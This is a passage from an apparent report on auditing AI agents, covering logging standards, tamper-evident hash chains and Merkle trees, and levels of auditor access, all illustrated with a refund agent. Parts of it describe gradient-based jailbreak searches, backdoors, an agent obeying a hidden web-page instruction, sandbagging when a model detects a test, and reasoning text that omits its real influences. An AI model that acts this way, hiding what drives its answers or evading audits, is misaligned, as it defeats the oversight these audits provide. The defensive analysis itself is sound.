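Security is the most serious reason for withholding test details. Reed and colleagues accept that these details can help attackers or leak into later models' training data, but argue that a developer can still publish one example question with the sensitive parts removed. This argument is convincing for example questions but weaker for prompting methods, where the useful details may be the dangerous ones.

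Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that disclosing a model's risks could invite lawsuits from people it harms. Ten companies they contacted did not take part in the Index. One said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses.

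The last excuse is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM disclosed every item about its model's inputs, including a cost of about $10 million. But IBM's model was small and competitors had less to gain from its details, so a frontier developer might not be able to do the same without harming its business. The case for more openness is stronger for security practices. Anthropic and Google withheld other information on security grounds, yet both described how they protect their weights in enough detail to earn the point.

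McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. Readers then know that someone competent has checked the omitted details. A government institute is unlikely to examine a refund agent, though, so the retailer's insurer would have to send its own auditor.

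## Logging formats and tamper-evident records

System cards and safety cases describe how an AI system behaves in general, but when a customer disputes a decision, an investigator needs to know what the system did in that one case. The best source is usually an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, did and produced. Engineers can fix most faults with a rough log, but an auditor or claims adjuster has to trace an entry to a particular decision and needs some reason to believe that nobody has changed the entry since it was written.

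### What a refund record should contain

An agent acts on authority that people gave it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five layers: the person who makes the request, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools that carry out the action. A log that names only "the refund agent" therefore leaves out most of what an investigator needs to establish: who instructed the system, which version ran, what it saw, which tools it called, what it did and who approved it.

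Suppose a customer receives a pair of $180 headphones on 20 October 2026 and asks to return them on 9 November. The agent refuses, and the customer complains. The record of that decision might look like this. (A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes.)

| Field | Entry | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 514,306; 9 November 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Where the decision comes in the sequence |
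| Case | R-20871 | Which order, emails and complaint belong with it |
| Who instructed the agent | Customer 4471, through the website's chat | Whose request started the task |
| Who ran the agent | The retailer, on the platform company's service | Who may hold further records |
| Versions | Model name and date as the developer reported them; instructions 12; tools 5 | Whether something had changed since the last test |
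| What the agent saw | Fingerprints of the message and two photos; order record: headphones, $180, delivered 20 October | What the decision could have depended on |
| Gaps in the input | Second photo did not open | What the agent did not see |
| Tools called | Order lookup: succeeded. Policy lookup: returned version 7. Payment: not called | Where the agent got its facts |
| What the agent did | Refused; reason "outside return period"; sent the customer a message | The outcome and the stated reason |
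| Who approved it | Nobody; a standing rule lets the agent refuse requests alone | Who is answerable |
| Fingerprints | Previous entry's and this entry's | Whether somebody has changed the log |
| Delete after | 9 November 2028 | How long the evidence will last |

The customer asked for a refund 20 days after delivery. Version 7 of the refund policy allowed 14 days, but version 8, in force since 1 November, allows 30. The policy lookup returned the old version, so the fault probably lies in the policy store rather than the model. If the log had not recorded the policy version, the refusal would have looked like a mistake by the model. The investigator can now search for every other refusal since 1 November that relied on version 7.

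### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU AI Act would require logs only if the retailer used the agent for something high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Three articles would then apply from December 2027:

- Article 12 requires a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after sale and to supervise its daily operation.
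- Article 19 makes the provider keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Six months would be short for a shop, since EU sellers are liable for faulty goods for at least two years.

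Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider largely decides which events are relevant.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that the Act also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. A company could therefore comply with a log that its own staff can edit without leaving a trace. It could be fined for giving an authority a falsified log, but only if the authority detected the falsification.

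### Two unfinished standards

Standards bodies are working out the details in ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, its European counterpart, which connects logging to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the international text had just reached its final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN, the European standards committee, lists May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, but only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

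An earlier draft of the international standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry with a time, source, event-type code, data and severity level. Errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, user requests, signs of bias and human interventions can trigger an entry. The company chooses which events to log according to risk, and its technical documentation must justify those choices and explain what happens when the log's memory is full. The drafters accept that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

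This flexibility suits a standard that has to cover both chatbots and lifts, but it gives an auditor little to enforce. The company must identify its own integrity requirements, and the standard lists integrity checks, which can reveal tampering, among the things that logging "can include".

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, requires that if a system could cause irreversible harm, the company keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, such as a refund that an AI agent approves but never pays.

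The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That would not settle the headphones dispute, because an agent can meet both conditions and still refuse the wrong customer. By contrast, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Guda, 2026) explains that US credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to state specific reasons that match the factors it actually considered. The lender's records therefore have to account for each individual decision.

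### Formats from software, cars and robots

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software companies a common way to record what their programs do. Its conventions for generative AI define standard names for the details of a model call. Each step becomes a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the step that caused it, so an engineer can follow a request through several programs. The conventions have separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded, which can reveal a substitution if the developer reports the model that responded.

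The conventions omit message text by default because it can be long and private. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is fine for finding out why an agent is slow, but if the retailer kept one trace in ten, there would be a 90% chance that the record of the headphones decision was missing.

Event data recorders in cars continually overwrite their memory and save the last few seconds when they detect a crash. For cars with a recorder, US rules long required five seconds of data from before the crash, and a 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds for later models. Cars with certain automated driving systems also record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps to show whether the driver or the system was in control.

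A crash recorder would be useful when payments surge out of control, because the sudden jump could trigger the software to save everything. It would be little help with a wrongful refusal, which looks like any other refusal until the customer complains.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would record what a robot sensed and did, along with its internal decisions, so investigators could find out why it acted. Of these formats, it is the closest to what the headphones case requires. But it works best in a robot with a distinct decision-making program whose choices can be recorded. A language model has no such program, and the nearest substitute is the reasoning text it writes.

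| Format | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | Times, models, amount of text processed, tool names, errors, links between steps | Message text, unless someone switches it on; policy versions and human approvals, unless the company adds its own fields; any proof against tampering |
| Vehicle event recorder | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belts and airbags around a crash | Ordinary driving, and what the driver or software perceived |
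| Recorder for automated driving | When the system was on, takeover requests, overrides and serious failures | Why the system chose a manoeuvre |
| Ethical black box | Sensor data, actions and internal decisions, with times | Causes inside a neural network that no separate decision step reveals |

For the refund agent, the practical choice is probably OpenTelemetry, set to record message text and every decision, with extra fields for the case, the policy version and the approver.

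### How to make changes detectable

Suppose somebody at the retailer wants to hide the policy fault. They change the delivery date in the log from 20 October to 2 October, which makes the refusal look correct under both versions of the policy. An ordinary database might show no trace of the change.

A hash chain makes the change detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a completely different one. The log software computes the fingerprint of each entry like this:

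h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_(i−1) is the fingerprint of the entry before it, || joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The fingerprint of entry 514,306 therefore depends on that entry and every earlier one. If an auditor recomputes the chain after the delivery date has changed, the results for entry 514,306 and all later entries no longer match the stored fingerprints.

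But the person who changed the date could also recompute the chain, which would make the forged log consistent. If the log has 600,000 entries at the end of the year, they would have to replace 85,695 fingerprints, which a laptop can do within seconds.

Somebody outside the company must therefore hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. The retailer could send it to its insurer every night. A forger could then rewrite the retailer's whole log, but the new chain would not match the 32-byte fingerprint in the insurer's files. A forger can still change entries made since the last fingerprint was sent, so a retailer worried about tampering within the day should send one every hour. If several outsiders hold copies, they also need to compare them. Otherwise the retailer could keep two logs and show one to the insurer and the other to the regulator.

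#### Proving one entry among 600,000

A hash chain is awkward for an outsider who wants to check only one decision. To check entry 514,306 against the year-end fingerprint, an investigator needs all 85,694 later entries, most of which concern other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software takes the fingerprint of every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. Each round roughly halves the number of fingerprints, so 600,000 entries take 20 rounds, because 600,000 is between 2^19 (524,288) and 2^20 (1,048,576).

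To prove the headphones record is in the tree, the retailer hands over the record and about 20 other fingerprints, one for each round. The investigator hashes the record, combines the result with the first fingerprint, combines that result with the second, and so on. If the final result equals the root that the insurer holds, the record was in the log when the retailer sent the root. The proof takes about 640 bytes and reveals no other customer's data. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. Public logs of website security certificates have used this method for more than a decade.

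### What tamper evidence misses

These methods cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. If a programmer's script pays refunds without going through the agent's normal software, the tree will be intact but will omit those refunds. An auditor can check for missing refunds by comparing the log with the retailer's bank records. Refusals are harder to check because no money moves. One solution is to give every customer a receipt with the entry's fingerprint as soon as they make a request. A customer whose receipt matches no entry in the log could then prove that the entry was missing.

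A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, so if an order system recorded the wrong delivery date, the log would preserve the mistake. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a record that stores a fingerprint of each source an agent relied on, so that an auditor can tell whether the source has changed since. Kadaboina accepts that this does not stop someone from inventing a source on a website they control.

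Software can also record less than it appears to, even when nobody intends to deceive. Ghanem and Al-Bander report on a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were correct only for the part the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend that each important record state whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what its maker excluded and why. The unopened photo in the headphones record serves this purpose.

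### Grading the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it without detection.

| Grade | Evidence | Example for the refund agent | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent's summary of its refusals | Almost any falsehood, including one by the agent |
| 1 | Logs that the company or its supplier controls | Entries in an ordinary database | Changes by staff or the supplier |
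| 2 | Signed entries in a Merkle tree whose root an outsider holds | The tree whose root the insurer receives | Entries that the supplier invented before sending the root |
| 3 | Entries from protected hardware that proves which code produced them | An agent that runs inside such hardware | A break-in to the hardware itself |

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's records, the auditor's independence, and how much technology the auditor shares with the system. The records get the grade of the weakest one that the audit's conclusion depends on, and the whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades. Even an audit by a regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it relied on the agent's account of itself.

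The scale is useful because it prompts an insurer to ask who could have changed a record, which a company doesn't answer by saying "we keep full logs". The accompanying figures are much weaker evidence. In one calculation, an internal team using ordinary logs and a second agent from the same model family finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure follows from assuming that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The team finds none of the faults in which staff rewrite the log, but only because of the assumption that nobody can detect these without tamper evidence.

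In the same model, grade 3 has no advantage over grade 2 unless the model includes a supplier that invents records before committing them. Protected hardware is therefore worth its cost only where someone has a reason to invent records. A retailer that claims insurance money for bad refunds might have one, but its insurer can check the payments against bank records, which is cheaper.

### Whether logs are enough in practice

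Guda and colleagues built a system to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Its agents' tools kept logs that were good enough for debugging, but an auditor could not use them to find the tool calls behind the decision on a particular applicant. The team fixed this by adding the case number to every tool call, which let internal auditors reconstruct the calls for any case. To do this, the team had to change and retest every existing tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that companies should build this in before they write the tools.

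The system had the same fault as the headphones example. The compliance department dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept using the old policy. Internal auditors discovered this, rather than the system's own monitoring. The paper is inconsistent about the cause. It blames a delay in human approval of new policies in one place, but elsewhere describes that approval step as the later remedy. In either case, logging policy versions helps only if somebody compares them with the policy in force.

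Guda and colleagues prove that a program can decide from the log alone whether a case meets five conditions, such as using only permitted tools, following an approved policy and leaving a traceable decision. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the logging software, that the entries contain the necessary fields, that the checks on permissions and policies are correct, and that nobody can alter the log. They name tool calls that bypass the software as the main practical danger. Even when all the assumptions hold, a complete log can record a wrong decision.

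This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and the underlying records are confidential. It is good evidence that a company can have plenty of logs and still be unable to explain a decision, but it does not show how common the problem is.

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argued in 2025 that investigators of AI agent incidents need not only activity logs but also documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools it used. They sort causes into factors within the system, factors in its surroundings (such as a hidden instruction in a web page), and errors in how the agent understood or planned the task. An investigator might see in the log that the refund agent read a hidden instruction and then paid, but would probably have to test the agent to learn why it obeyed.

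None of these works measured how often investigators find the true cause from a log. A researcher could plant known faults in a test version of the refund agent, give investigators logs of different quality, and count the correct explanations. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to set their thresholds through a study with planted faults.

### Cost, privacy and shared responsibility

Text logs are cheap to store. If each refund record with its messages takes 50 kilobytes, a year's decisions take 30 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte. An agent that works by looking at a screen costs much more to log. At 100 megabytes of screenshots per task, the same number of tasks would fill 60 terabytes and cost over $1,000 a month. Logging can also slow a system down, and the logs have to be searchable.

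Privacy law is a more serious limit. Customers' messages can mention illness, debts or other people, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when the purpose ends. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but that does not justify keeping every message forever. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the later links, so the headphones record stores only fingerprints of the message and photos. The retailer can then delete the originals without disturbing the chain.

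When a log keeps only the hash of a deleted message, an investigator who arrives later can confirm that the message existed but can't read it. Short messages need extra protection. Anyone could hash a list of likely messages and look for a match, so the software should add a random number to each message before hashing it and delete that number with the message.

#### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not include everything that influenced the answer. In the headphones case, the written reason might be that 20 days is more than 14, and the policy lookup would support it. If a message being in Spanish also made the agent more likely to refuse, that might well be missing from the text.

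In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions to test whether models' reasoning text disclosed what influenced their answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but an auditor would need evidence before assuming the problem has gone. Reasoning text can suggest what to check, but on its own it is weak evidence of what caused an answer.

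Rerunning the case is not a simple remedy either. Kadaboina notes that models on a developer's servers can give different answers to the same input even with randomness switched off, partly because of how the hardware groups calculations and partly because developers update models without notice. A single rerun that approves the headphones refund would therefore prove little. If the same version is still available, an investigator could instead submit the request many times in English and in Spanish and compare the refusal rates.

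#### Several companies, several logs

The retailer, the platform company and the model's developer may each hold part of the record. Kadaboina observes that suppliers' records come in different formats, which an outside auditor cannot combine without custom work. The AI Act's retention duties cover only the logs under each company's control, so they don't solve this. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer complains after 40, the retailer may never learn whether a safety filter changed the answer.

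Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a similar gap in hiring systems. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements but may depend on the model's developer for the technical evidence. The researchers developed this analysis with bank staff using a simplified example, so it identifies the problem without measuring it.

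OpenTelemetry can pass one tracking number through all three companies' systems, much as Guda and colleagues did with case numbers inside one organisation. The companies would still have to agree on how long to keep their parts of the record and who may see them. A retailer is most likely to get those terms before it signs the contract, and its insurer could make them a condition of cover.

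## What an auditor can conclude from each kind of access: theory and technical argument

A complete log shows what the refund agent did last month, but not how it would answer a message that no customer has sent yet. To learn that, an auditor has to test the agent, and what the auditor can conclude from those tests depends on how much of the system they can access. Most of the case for deeper access rests on argument and mathematics, although experiments comparing levels of access can check parts of it.

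### What each kind of access adds

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether customers can trick the refund agent into paying. With black-box access, the auditor writes manipulative messages and reads the replies. There are too many possible messages to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that such tests are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). A black-box auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a message filter stops an attack, the auditor does not learn what the model would have done without the filter.

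White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input changed slightly. Software can use the gradients to search step by step for messages that make the model misbehave. It often finds strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to write. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor without access to a closed model's weights can therefore still get some of the benefit from an open one.

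An auditor with white-box access can also alter the activations directly. If the agent still refuses to pay when the auditor pushes its internal state towards paying, that is more reassuring than its refusal of any list of messages. The auditor can instead look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal representations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless replies. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the classifier is, though, and Casper and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

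Finally, the auditor can train the model further. In several studies, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This risk matters to a regulator who worries about stolen weights, but less to the retailer's insurer, because the retailer's customers cannot retrain the model.

Outside-the-box access mainly helps an auditor find the causes of faults. If the agent refuses valid claims in Spanish, training records might show that only English speakers rated the example decisions. The developer's test results would show which faults the developer already knew about, so the auditor could look for others. Researchers who searched training datasets in wide use found child-abuse material that others had overlooked and that black-box tests might never have revealed.

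| Access | What the auditor can do | What this could show about the refund agent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read decisions | Its error rate on those requests; that a particular trick works | Failures that no test set off; causes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each word | How close it came to paying when it refused | Most of what happens inside the model |
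| White-box | Search with gradients, study activations, retrain | Whether it withstands much stronger attacks; what the model can do without its safeguards | How the developer built the model and what staff knew |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, data, documents and test results; question staff | Where a fault came from, and whether anyone ignored it | Whether the documents match the running system |

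Independent outsiders usually get the least access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access unless the company cooperates.

### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit should always include black-box access, though such access is not always enough. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's "skeleton", meaning its structure without its weights. Two developers could use the same version of any one of these and still get models that behave differently, so an auditor can learn how a system behaves only from the trained model.

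The other kinds of access can still help an auditor ask useful questions. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked Facebook to justify the weighting, but could not have worked out from the formula alone how much misinformation users would see.

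Black-box tests also have practical advantages. They reveal few trade secrets. An insurer can run the same test on retailers whose agents use different models, and repeat it after every update. The auditor can test situations that have not happened yet, such as a faulty price list. The method works better on AI systems than on people, because a hiring manager who knows about a test can fake different preferences, and no manager will assess thousands of invented applicants.

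Cen and Alur go too far in stating that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Such a guarantee requires at least that the auditor test the same version, in the same set-up, that customers use, and they later list this as a problem for future work.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or reasoning, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They differ mainly over routine audits. Cen and Alur think full access to a developer's training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each. They are probably right about measuring the refund agent's error rate. But if the retailer claims that no message can trick the agent,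 Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because no finite number of queries can establish that without further assumptions.

#### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption, much like the presumption of innocence. The choice of presumption affects how much a company wants to disclose.

Suppose a rule allows the refund agent an error rate of up to 1%, and the retailer hands over only 100 randomly chosen decisions, all correct. An auditor who presumes compliance would pass the retailer, because the sample contains no evidence against it. An auditor who presumes non-compliance could not pass it, because an agent with a 1% error rate would still get 100 decisions in a row right about 37% of the time. The retailer would need to show 299 correct decisions in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Companies therefore have an incentive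 to disclose little when auditors presume compliance, and to disclose more when auditors presume non-compliance.

New York City's rules for hiring tools require enough data for a bias audit to be "statistically significant" but do not specify what auditors should presume about the tool before testing it. This gap is serious because a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If auditors presume that a tool is fair, and it is, they will get a significant result only by chance, however much data they collect.

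Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would move part of the burden of proof to the company even where the law presumes compliance.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor sends the refund agent 3,000 independent test requests and finds no wrongful refund. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

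(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 50,000 requests a month, that allows up to 50 wrongful refunds, worth up to $25,000. The true number may be zero, but the auditor cannot establish that from these tests. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16%, or 79 refunds a month. To lower the bound to one refund a month, the auditor would need 150,000 tests without a failure, as many requests as the agent handles in three months.

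Passing all 3,000 tests is enough evidence for some decisions. An agent that wrongly pays one request in 300, like the riskier one in the earlier insurance example, would fail about ten of the tests on average and almost certainly at least one. But passing them all cannot confirm that an agent is as good as the safer one, which wrongly pays one request in 3,000.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 messages and reworded each 100 times, the results might provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the bound would then be close to 10%.

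Even with independent tests, the calculation depends on two assumptions:

- **The tests resemble real use.** Customers change their habits, and dishonest ones adapt to whatever works. An auditor who copies last spring's requests will include few of December's unwanted gifts.
- **The system behaves the same when tested.** The platform company might give the auditor a version with stricter filters, or change the agent's tools the week after. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions. A model may also behave differently because it detects a test, and one that deliberately underperforms is said to be sandbagging.

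Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzes failures triggered by a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If the trigger appears in a share ε of test requests, m tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, the expected error of any estimate based on such tests is at least proportional to this probability.

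The agent might wrongly pay whenever a customer attaches a particular courier's damage form. If the form appears in one test request in 10,000, then 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of missing it. If the retailer then switched to that courier and the form appeared in one real request in 100, the agent would make 500 wrongful payments a month, worth up to $250,000.

Srivastava's result shows that more test requests of the same kind are a poor remedy, but it concerns the worst case and does not show how many real models have such triggers. A random sample of real decisions largely avoids both problems for the month it covers, and a daily refund limit caps the loss in later months.

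### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems found" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. A high level does not mean the system is safe, since an auditor can be highly confident that its safeguards are bad.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
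|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For a few weeks or months: several versions of one system through its programming interface, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | For months: some model internals, unredacted safety cases, samples of logs and data, staff in several departments | That the parts sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own release rules | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
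| AAL-3, high | For years: all models and training data, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: all of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

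Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. The most advanced could be, for example, companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best at the time. AAL-4 is for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. The cost figures are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set dates for the two highest levels.

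The levels apply to a whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead. For example, an auditor might test a developer's flagship model while the refund platform uses a cheaper variant, or the platform might add a payment tool after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window may become dangerous when software links it to other tools. A developer might also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of these errors.

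AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an insurer could rely much on the result, because the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. At $1 million, such an audit is far too expensive for one retailer. If 1,000 retailers that use the same model split the cost, each pays $1,000, and the audit covers the model that could make them all fail at once. Each retailer would still need a cheaper check of its own agent.

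The Illinois audit does not fit neatly on this scale. Its auditor can read unredacted documents, as an AAL-2 auditor can, but has no express right to query the model, which even AAL-1 requires.

### How to give access without leaking secrets

Developers fear that deeper access will lead to leaks, and several methods reduce that risk. The oldest is on-site review, in which the auditor works at the developer's premises, often on the developer's computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site review can already give an auditor white-box access to a model, but the auditor still has to trust that it is the same model customers use.

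Remote access can come close to white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, where auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. The auditor could also develop the tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. This is difficult because some seemingly harmless results would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights.

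#### Secure enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest. Its memory is encrypted, so even the machine's operating system cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what software an enclave has loaded. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint of the software. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

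*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running safety tests in enclaves. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and a signed result goes into a public register, which users can later check to confirm that they are using the audited model. This would address the worry about developers swapping models after an audit, but it would not show that the test was any good. It also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. In a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined ran evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

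#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different model. It can then prove a statement about that model.

*NanoZK* (2026) uses this method to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, which would expose a developer that secretly substituted a cheaper model. The paper measures proofs only for small components, and its figures for GPT-2, a 2019 model, are projections. Proofs take on the order of minutes, which is too slow for real-time chat. If each refund decision took one minute to prove, proving a month's decisions would take about 35 days of computing, but proving a sample of 299 would take about five hours.

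In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a finished model scores on sequences of text without revealing its weights or training data. They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover only some of the model's operations, so a full proof would take longer. Such a proof also has the same weaknesses as the underlying test, so even a perfect proof of 3,000 clean results would not lower the 0.1% bound.

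#### Tiered access

Under tiered access, the confidential information an auditor sees depends on what the job requires. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out such a scheme. It has three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which correspond roughly to black-, grey- and white-box access, and it rates the security risks of each type of access as low, medium or high. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

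Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk in these ratings, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Queries and test results carry the least, but someone with only black-box access can still collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy. OpenAI stated in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. Hurel and colleagues pair each risk with controls such as logged sessions, passwords that expire automatically and contracts that require auditors to destroy data.

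The ratings are expert judgements, and few of the examples behind them involve auditors. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. The leak shows the danger of handing over a copy. On-site review and enclaves avoid that danger because the auditor doesn't receive one.

| Method | What it can prove | Main cost | Readiness |
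|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | What the auditor saw on the developer's machines | Travel, staff time and secure rooms | Usable now |
| Remote white-box analysis | How the model on the server responds to the auditor's methods | Special software, and disputes over which results are safe to release | Partly available; flexible versions are still a research problem |
| Secure enclave | That a known test ran on a known model and gave this result | Suitable chips and engineering work | Pilots on small systems |
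| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model gave this answer or score | Heavy computing for each proof | Research |
| Tiered access | Nothing by itself; it decides who may see what | Vetting, monitoring and administration | Usable now, without a shared standard |

An insurer should ask what an auditor saw, because access labels are inconsistent. Permission to retrain a model counts as white-box access for Casper and colleagues but can fall under the middle level in the RUSI scheme. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" differently, for the logs, instructions and tool records that a company like the retailer holds.

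### What developers are willing to show

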